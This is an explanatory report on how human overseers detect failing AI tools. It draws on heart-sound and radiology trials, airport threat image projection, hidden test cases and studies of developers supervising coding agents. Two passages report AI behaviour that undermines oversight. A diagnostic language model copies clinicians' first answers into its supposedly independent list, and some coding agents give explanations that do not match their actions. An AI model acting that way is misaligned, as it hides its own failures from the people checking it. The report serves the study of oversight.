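An overseer can catch individual errors without realising that the whole system has deteriorated. Suppose the radiologist's hospital buys a new CT scanner whose images differ slightly from the AI tool's training images, and the tool starts missing three times as many bleeds. She adds each missed bleed to her report and tells nobody. Her catch rate is excellent, but her colleagues on other shifts still trust the tool as much as before.

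Noticing that an AI's performance is declining is therefore a separate skill from catching its errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 48 participants, who classified heart sounds while the AI advising them got steadily worse.

### Forty recordings and a failing AI

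The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors, though the paper calls them all physicians. Each listened to 40 recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal (with a murmur, for example). The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was wrong more often in each successive block of ten recordings.

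| Block | AI accuracy | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Recordings the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

The last column hardly changes, so someone who tracked only how often the AI raised an alarm would have seen nothing odd, even when all its answers were wrong. To notice the decline, participants had to compare the advice with what they heard. In the last block they had one more clue, because the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording.

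Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's advice just before each recording. The other half classified the recording first, rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and hope that committing to an answer first will make people think harder before changing it. The first answers also served as a baseline for performance without the AI.

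With the AI's advice, average accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly, probably because the researchers had piloted the recordings to make the blocks about equally difficult. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although the blocks always came in the same order and Schlicker and colleagues do not rule out order effects. The mismatched pictures also seem not to have impaired people's judgement on their own, since people saw the same pictures when they gave their unaided answers in the last block. The mismatch could still have changed how people used the advice.

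Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) reported a decline. That figure may be too high, because being asked about changes could lead people to assume there were some. No group worked with a stable AI, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a decline when there was none.

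### How soon anyone could have noticed

The procedure included no feedback on the answers, so disagreement with the AI was the main evidence that it was failing. Suppose a physician is right about 75 per cent of recordings on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In a choice between two answers, she and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*agreement = (her accuracy × AI accuracy) + (her error rate × AI error rate)*

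When the AI is 90 per cent accurate, they disagree on 30 per cent of recordings. They disagree on 45 per cent when its accuracy is 60 per cent, on 50 per cent when its accuracy is 50 per cent, and on 75 per cent when its accuracy is zero.

A rise from 3 to 4.5 disagreements in ten is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Even if she knew which change to look for and kept a perfect count, she would typically need about 60 recordings before her disagreements were 20 times as likely under the lower reliability as under the higher one, and the second block had only ten. By the same standard, she would need only about seven recordings to detect a collapse from 90 per cent to zero.

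It would therefore be unfair to blame anyone for missing the decline in the second block, and perhaps in the third. The last block is different, because a careful listener had enough evidence before it ended. (Counting is also a crude method. If the AI calls a loud, unmistakable murmur normal, one recording may be enough to make her suspicious.)

A physician who is better at the underlying task would need far fewer recordings to detect a decline. One who is right 95 per cent of the time would need about 14 to detect the first drop, instead of 60. One who is right only half the time would disagree with the AI on half the recordings however accurate it was, so could never detect a decline this way.

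### Doubting oneself before the AI

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who judged first to override more of the wrong advice. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The scores varied a lot, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. This is not enough evidence to conclude that judging first does harm, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

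In that block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one, so people who judged first could only lose accuracy by following it. If 75 per cent of their first answers were correct, they must have changed about three in ten of those to wrong answers to end at 52.1 per cent. They had formed their own judgement, as the method requires, but had no particular reason to think it better than the AI's.

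Their confidence ratings suggest why. On five-point scales, their confidence and their trust in the AI both fell from roughly 3.4 to just over 3.0 during the trial. But among people who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers had clearly dropped by the third block, and trust in the AI only by the fourth. Their unaided answers were still about as accurate as before. The participants seem to have taken the growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they themselves were getting worse.

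This was a reasonable mistake for people who believed what they had read about the AI. If a physician is right 75 per cent of the time and thinks the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, then the chance that the AI is the one who is right when they disagree is:

*(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89*

With the AI's true accuracy of 60 per cent in the second block, the answer is 0.33, so she would defer to the AI in disagreements where she was usually right. Schlicker and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led people to doubt themselves. A hospital that quotes the supplier's accuracy figure to its radiologists could make a later decline in accuracy harder for them to notice.

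Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they have noticed a change. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people judged whether 300 images contained more orange or more blue, using an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Trust stayed flat in both groups, while the accuracy of people's final answers rose or fell with the aid's reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) repeated the task with another 80 people who were told the right answer after every image, and trust still did not follow reliability.

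It would be more useful to ask the overseer how many of the last 20 outputs they think were right. An examiner can check this estimate against the true number. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, treat the estimate as a key influence on how well people work with automation.

### Does it help to judge first?

Other experiments have had mixed results. The closest parallel is *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 150 members of the public judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, and the AI's advice contradicted the evidence in the last of three cases. Among participants who made a judgment before seeing that advice, 66.2 per cent were right at first, but only 43.2 per cent were right afterwards. Their final accuracy was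 not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent among participants who saw the advice before judging.

Only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with the AI in that case. Another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements pointed clearly one way. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, which fits the loss of confidence in the heart-sound trial.

Judging first has worked better in other experiments. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people choosing healthier meals were better at resisting wrong advice if they had answered before seeing it. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment.

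In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs, either before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The order made no difference to final accuracy. But among physicians who also received explanations from a language model, seeing the AI first raised the share who were "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

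The results don't support a claim that strong. Without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases, and each physician saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. Many would have got all of those cases wrong without AI, and they would still have met the definition of deferential.

When the AI is usually right, the order may matter little. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians and found diagnostic scores of 85 per cent when a language model gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did. The difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points.

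Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI was copying the clinicians. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. This is a serious problem for an overseer watching for decline, because a tool that copies her answers will produce fewer disagreements as it gets worse. To prevent this, the software has to hide her first judgement from the AI.

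A hospital might still ask radiologists to judge first, even if this doesn't make them more resistant to bad advice, because it would not otherwise have a record of every disagreement.

### An AI that is always wrong

When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. In the last block, anyone who noticed the pattern could have reversed the AI's advice and scored 100 per cent. The AI was least informative in the third block, when it classified three of the five abnormal hearts and three of the five normal hearts as abnormal, so its advice was no better than a coin toss.

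People find this pattern hard to learn unless someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss two-choice reasoning questions with a language model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people got feedback after each conversation, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the one that had always been right. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right model 38 per cent.

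However, reversing the advice would be a bad habit in a hospital. The supplier might repair the tool overnight, and when there are many possible diagnoses, ruling one out does not identify the right one. A radiologist who discovers that the tool is always wrong should stop relying on it and report the fault.

Feedback does not guarantee that people learn, either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way,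 so the drug was useless.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

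In the first experiment, the physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. They rated the drug close to 70 for these patients in both experiments, so they may simply have reported how many treated patients got better. This would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

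Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial, and they did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. The labels were also wrong from the start, so the trial did not test whether physicians would notice a decline. But a radiologist could easily make the same mistake with a failing tool. If she double-checks only the scans on which it has marked something, she will find its false highlights but not the bleeds it has begun to miss.

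### Two criteria of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person would unaided. The same people can meet one criterion and fail the other.

In the first block, participants scored 81.5 per cent with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time. They failed the first criterion, because they would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice. They apparently met the second, since Schlicker and colleagues report scores below the unaided baseline only for the later blocks. In the last block, participants scored 58.3 per cent with an AI that was always wrong, so they easily met the first criterion. They failed the second because they did worse than people working unaided.

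Each criterion is too easy to meet on its own. Someone tossing a coin would meet the first by beating the AI in the last block. A physician who is right 75 per cent of the time can meet the second by ignoring the AI, even if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and listening to it would be better for her patients.

A stricter standard would require the pair to do at least as well as the AI alone or the unaided person, whichever is better. The participants did not meet this standard in any block. It may be too strict for some jobs, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. An overseer who slightly lowers total accuracy by querying too many normal hearts could still make patients safer if she catches the murmurs the AI misses.

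### Scoring the detection of decline

An examiner could give candidates two long sessions, one in which the tool stays reliable and one in which it deteriorates, without telling them which is which. Candidates would need a way to report a problem at any moment. Participants in the heart-sound trial could describe what they had noticed only at the end, so the researchers could not tell whether someone had become suspicious at recording 12 or recording 39.

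| What to score | Evidence | What would lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| When she noticed | Number of outputs between the start of the decline and her report | Reporting a decline in the stable session |
| What she reported | The kind of error, when it seemed to begin, and example scans | "The AI seems off today" |
| Whether she escalated it | Whom she told, how urgently, and what she proposed for scans already reported | Quietly working around the fault |

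Examiners should judge how long a person takes to notice a decline against how soon it could be detected. If even a perfect count of disagreements would take 60 scans to reveal the decline, they should not fail someone for missing it after 20. To make the decline detectable within the session, they could make it steeper, lengthen the session or make some of the errors more obvious. They should also include gradual and fluctuating declines, because the trial tested only an abrupt one.

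Her accuracy while the AI is getting worse also matters, because she may protect patients before she can explain what is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes dividing each later score by the person's score before the AI deteriorated. It then records how far performance falls, how much is lost in total and how long recovery takes. Suppose two radiologists score 80 per cent before the AI deteriorates. One then scores 60, 80 and 80 per cent in the next three blocks, and the other scores 60 per cent in all three. Both fall by a quarter at the worst point, but the average loss over the three blocks is about 8 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second.

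Liu warns that someone who rejects all AI advice can look resilient on such measures, so examiners also have to report how much that person gains from the tool when it works.

With that safeguard, a failing AI may reveal more about individuals than a good one. A standard formula, KR-21, estimates the reliability of a set of *k* right-or-wrong items from the mean number correct (*M*) and the standard deviation (*s*):

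*reliability = k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M)/(k × s²)]*

For the last ten heart recordings, this gives about 0.69, which is high for such a short test. For the first ten it gives about −0.16, which in practice counts as zero. It is negative because the scores varied slightly less than chance alone would predict. The value is probably higher for the last ten because the AI was wrong on all of them, so a person's decision to believe or disbelieve it affected every answer. The figure measures consistency within one sitting, so it does not show that the same people would resist a broken AI a month later.

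They might well become less sceptical. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Either way, if the AI got worse in the second year, its users would be less suspicious than a test in the first month would suggest, so the hospital should repeat the test.

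One radiologist, however good she is, may also see too few scans to detect a small decline in reasonable time. If 30 radiologists each compare their readings with the tool's on 20 scans a day and record any disagreements, the hospital gets 600 comparisons a day. A candidate who promptly reports every disagreement but never suspects a wider fault could still be a useful overseer, as long as somebody at the hospital adds up the reports.

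## Hidden tests in airport X-ray screening

People taking a test expect errors and see far more of them than they do at work, so they may be more alert than usual. Airports avoid this problem by testing X-ray screeners on the job. Software adds pictures of weapons to the images of passengers' bags, and the screeners don't know which bags it has chosen.

### Maximum and typical performance

In 1988, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues distinguished maximum from typical performance. Maximum performance is what people achieve over a short time when they know they are being assessed and try their hardest. Typical performance is what they do day after day. Sackett's team found only a weak relationship between supermarket cashiers' speed in a short test and the speed their tills recorded on ordinary days.

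An exam mostly measures how well overseers perform at their best. A radiologist who passes has shown that she can catch an AI tool's errors, but not that she still catches them late in a shift with a queue of scans waiting.

Doctors show a similar gap. For *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues sent four unannounced actors to Dutch general practitioners during normal surgery hours. The doctors later saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in a test where they knew they should do their best. Their total scores in the two settings were almost unrelated, although the relationship was stronger once the researchers allowed for consultation time and efficiency. The researchers concluded that a doctor who performs below standard in practice does not necessarily lack competence. Similarly, if a radiologist passes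 her examination but then misses errors at work, more teaching may not help her.

An examination can also make people look worse than they are. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues had radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists had done better in the clinic, perhaps because real patients depended on the result. So a hospital can't predict clinical performance by subtracting a few points from every examination score.

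### How threat image projection works

The airport system is called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked for cabin baggage at one European airport:

1. A screener logs in at the X-ray machine with a personal ID and inspects bags for about 20 minutes before moving to another position.
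2. The software picks a picture from a library of about 1,000, which show bombs, guns, knives and other items from several angles. It projects the picture at a random position into the X-ray image of a real bag. It did this to about 2.9 per cent of bags.
3. The screener presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
4. A message immediately reveals whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
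5. The software logs a hit or a miss under the screener's ID.

A screener who misses a fictitious item also gets a message (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The airport then calculates each screener's hit rate, the equivalent of an overseer's catch rate. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the machine.

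Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the bags, so the software can show them a stored image of an entire bag. Some of these images show a bag with a bomb and others show a harmless bag, which lets the airport count false alarms. The airport can't count them properly for cabin baggage, because a screener who raises the alarm over a bag with no fictitious item added to its image may have spotted a real knife.

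A hospital would have the same choice. It could alter the AI tool's output for a current patient, or add an old scan to the queue with the tool's output, where the correct answer is already known. Some of the old scans could come with correct outputs, so the hospital could measure how often staff wrongly override the tool as well as how often they catch its errors.

### How well the hit rate measures a screener

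Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on even days with the same screener's hit rate on odd days. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The cabin images were so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the scores barely separated good screeners from bad ones. The checked-luggage images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so luck mattered less.

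Buser and colleagues had far more data, with about 1.2 million fictitious items shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years. Reliability rose with the number of items just as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. But the number of items that a screener had to see for a given reliability roughly doubled during the study:

| Reliability | Items needed, first half-year | Items needed, last half-year | Average over eight half-years |
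|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Hit rates had risen, so screeners again differed less from one another. They may have become better at finding weapons or come to recognise the pictures, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

On the average figures, one fictitious item has a reliability of about 0.02, far below the 0.10 assumed earlier for one station of a clinical examination. Airports can tolerate this because each screener sees so many bags. If a radiologist also needed 214 planted errors, and the hospital planted them in 2.9 per cent of her scans, she would have to read about 7,400 scans, which would take about 370 working days at 20 scans a day. The supplier would probably have updated the tool by then. Harder and more carefully chosen errors would shorten the time needed, as such items did for checked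 luggage.

The test images can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the weapon through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or at an angle that made it seem to float. In others, the weapon looked genuine but lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with the weapon inside a bag.

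A screener who learns to look for the floating guns in test images will get a high hit rate on the tests without getting any better at finding real guns. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the hit rate is useful for comparing screeners, but they expect it to overstate how many real weapons the screeners would find.

### Tests with real objects

Airports can check this with covert tests, where someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 such tests, which was lower than their hit rate on fictitious items. A screener whose hit rate on fictitious items was one standard deviation above the average had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise 79 per cent to about 85.

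This relationship is modest, but it is direct evidence for Kane's extrapolation step, the inference from test performance to job performance. Studies of AI oversight mostly lack such evidence. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Covert tests are more realistic, but each one takes a person, a bag and some planning. The screeners in the study had an average of about 2.5 tests each over four years. With so few, chance alone gives an individual's result a standard error of about 26 percentage points. Covert tests are better suited to judging a whole checkpoint, including the hand searches that threat image projection can't test. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that American checkpoints failed to stop 95 per cent of the dangerous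 items in an internal government test in 2015. IFSEC Global reports a failure rate above 70 per cent in another undercover test. These figures depend heavily on how well the testers hide things, so they can't be compared with the European 79 per cent.

### Why people miss rare things

Threat image projection also exists because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people are bad at finding things they hardly ever see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked non-experts to look for tools, with no time limit, in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

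Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar effects in professionals, including newly trained airport screeners and specialists who check cells for signs of cervical cancer. The most useful study for a hospital is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, because it planted cases in real clinical work.

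Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers and everyone knew it was a study. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers there, compared with the 30 per cent missed in ordinary work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

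The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so Evans and colleagues can't be sure that rarity caused the whole gap. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain it, since the radiologists should have tried harder with what they took to be real patients. Their result seems to conflict with Gur's finding that radiologists did better in the clinic, but the two studies used different kinds of cases. Gur's team compared readings of cases that had come through the clinic in the usual way, while Evans and colleagues deliberately chose fairly subtle cancers.

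Rarity seems to change people's willingness to report something more than their ability to see it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response bias moved 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Shifts tended to be largest in small studies, which suggests the average may be too high, but the direction is hardly in doubt.

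A particular kind of target can also be rare when targets overall are common. *Airport Scanner* is a phone game in which players search bags, half of which contain a prohibited item. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that players found 92 per cent of items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of the 30 rarest items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs describe detection of such items as "disturbingly poor". A radiologist who expects the tool to make mistakes may therefore still miss a kind that it makes once a year.

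### When a third of the outputs are wrong

These results make it risky to treat an examination score as a prediction of performance at work. In the 40-scan test described earlier, Reader A caught nine of the tool's 12 errors and overrode three of its 28 correct outputs, but at work the tool might be wrong in only one of every 50 scans.

In Evans and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' response bias, calculated by the formula given earlier, was about 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. If Reader A's bias rose by the same amount and her sensitivity stayed the same, her catch rate would fall from 75 per cent in the examination to about 59 per cent at work, and her false override rate from 11 to about 5 per cent.

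This is only an illustration. The errors she looks for would not become as rare as the cancers did, so the shift might be smaller. But the mammogram readers' sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 rather than 1.8 by the same formulas, and a similar drop would make her miss more errors. All these studies concern rare cancers and weapons, and AI errors are a slightly different target because the overseer sees an output that already suggests an answer.

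The examination might still rank radiologists correctly if rarity affects them all about equally. But the hospital shouldn't tell patients that its overseers catch 75 per cent of the tool's errors.

Planting fewer errors could make the examination more like the job. But with one error in every 50 scans, measuring the catch rate reasonably precisely would take 30 hours of reading, instead of the two calculated earlier. A hidden test avoids this extra reading, because the radiologist has to read the ordinary scans between the planted ones anyway.

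The examination may also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Wolfe's team tried several ways of helping people find rare targets, and most failed. A burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that it also produced more false alarms. An examination full of errors is similar to that practice, so a radiologist may be unusually suspicious on her next shift. A hospital comparing her examination results with her performance on the job should wait a few weeks before planting errors in her work.

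### The British proposal for mystery shopping

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for technical and compliance staff, proposes similar tests for people who review AI decisions. In these mystery shopping exercises, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Their stated purpose is to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

Taken literally, this means that the reviewer receives the misleading information after disagreeing. That would test whether people stand by a correct judgement when the system contradicts it. The ICO may instead have meant that the organisation should plant misleading information in cases where the reviewer ought to disagree, which is much closer to what airports do.

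An employer could try both on the recruiting manager who barely looks at applicants the tool has marked red. It could invent a strong applicant, have the tool mark the application red and see whether the manager moves it forward anyway. If the manager does, the employer could then have the tool falsely state that the applicant lacks a required qualification that is listed on the form. Overriding the tool and then giving in to it is a different problem from never opening the application.

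The ICO lists the exercises as an option to consider, not as one of its ways to meet expectations, which include logging each override and the reasons for it. The guidance does not specify how many exercises to run or what counts as a pass. The airport studies and the Boston experiment offer more practical detail than the ICO's two sentences for an organisation that wants a working model.

### Harm, consent and resentment

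Unlike a fictitious bomb in an airport X-ray, a planted AI error can hurt someone. If a hospital hides the AI tool's mark on a real bleed and the radiologist misses the bleed, the patient is worse off because of the test. The hospital should use old scans instead. Evans and colleagues gave their old scans invented names and record numbers, and prevented anyone from filing an official interpretation of them. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned at that point that the case was planted.

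Planting fictitious scans works well for screening mammograms, which the Boston radiologists read hours or days after the appointment. In an emergency department, reading a fictitious scan takes time that a real patient may need, and a radiologist who finds a bleed will phone a ward about a patient who doesn't exist. The hospital could plant scans only when the queue is short and reveal them before anyone makes a call. But then it would never test radiologists during the busiest hours, when they are probably most likely to miss something, and no safeguard in these studies solves that problem.

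People can consent to hidden tests without knowing when each one will come. All 14 Boston radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and airport screeners know that the software monitors them, though not when the next fictitious item will appear. But the radiologists were volunteers in a research study, and an employee who would lose her job by refusing has not consented in the same sense. A hospital can tell her the rules beforehand, let staff help write them and show her all her results, but her participation would still not be voluntary.

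Staff are likely to resent hidden tests if they can lose money or work because of the results, as they can at some airports. Employers can partly address this by not punishing people for bad luck. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year of their study, 82 per cent of screeners had seen too few fictitious items to reach that level. Until a hospital has enough data on a radiologist, it should use her results only to give her feedback. Supporters of threat image projection expect feedback to motivate screeners, but neither Buser's team nor Riz à Porta's measured whether screeners welcome it.

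A second reader may be a better use of money if the only goal is to miss fewer cancers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images.

### Recognising the plants

Airports replace their test pictures so that screeners don't learn to recognise them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study changed at least 10 per cent each year, but hit rates still rose slowly. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy pictures once the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent, and checking new ones for visible flaws. A hospital that tests radiologists this way can use its AI tool's own past mistakes, which are better material because they show no trace of editing. But it may run short of them, and after an update the old outputs may look different from the new ones. The hospital could check for this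 by asking a few radiologists to guess which outputs were planted. If they do better than chance, it needs new test cases.

The opposite mistake, taking a real error for a planted one, may be more dangerous. A radiologist who notices that the tool has missed three bleeds in a week may assume that the hospital is testing her, and not report that the tool is getting worse. Similarly, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only the threats that the software inserts may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fictitious item. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

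If the hospital revealed every planted error as soon as the radiologist filed her report, she would know that any error without a message was real. But in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people who learned the right answer after every image became even more reluctant to report rare targets. Most of the time, the right answer was that the image was empty. A hospital would send messages only about planted errors, so the effect there might be weaker or even reversed. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who oversee AI.

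## Supervising AI agents that write and run software

The supervisor of an AI agent oversees a system that acts, whereas airport screeners and radiologists judge images that don't change while they look at them. When she asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it reads the existing files, plans a repair, edits the code, runs it and tries again if something breaks. She can undo most edits, but she can't take back a message that the agent has already sent, for example, to a thousand patients.

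Before the agent starts, the supervisor decides what it may change. She then approves or amends its plan, watches it work, reviews the result and recovers from any mistakes. A test in which she only accepted or rejected finished outputs would leave out most of this work.

### What developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. They found four kinds of oversight work, which they call a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

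| Kind of work | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Listed things the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions | They felt they had little control over how the agent worked |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into pieces they could test separately | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log, if they looked at all | The agent's explanations did not always match its actions |
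| Post hoc review | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for corrections | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every correction |

The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. To test monitoring, an examiner would need a task long enough for the agent to go wrong partway through.

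Agents produced more code than the developers could comfortably read, so the developers skimmed it, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also trusted the agent when they knew too little to check its work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

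Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair given the amount of code. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Records of real projects don't settle the question either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-written changes received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean the reviewers were more careful or the code was worse.

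### How many hidden defects people catch

To count the errors that people miss, researchers need to know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a planted defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

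Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far each review got before it failed:

| Where the 43 unsuccessful reviews stopped | Number |
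|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A catch rate would give the same score to someone who only reruns the example and someone who tests a refund but overlooks the wrong balance. The first person has to learn to think about what could go wrong, while the second already knows what to test.

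Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their reviews succeeded. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator, but only for comparing one person's work on different tasks.

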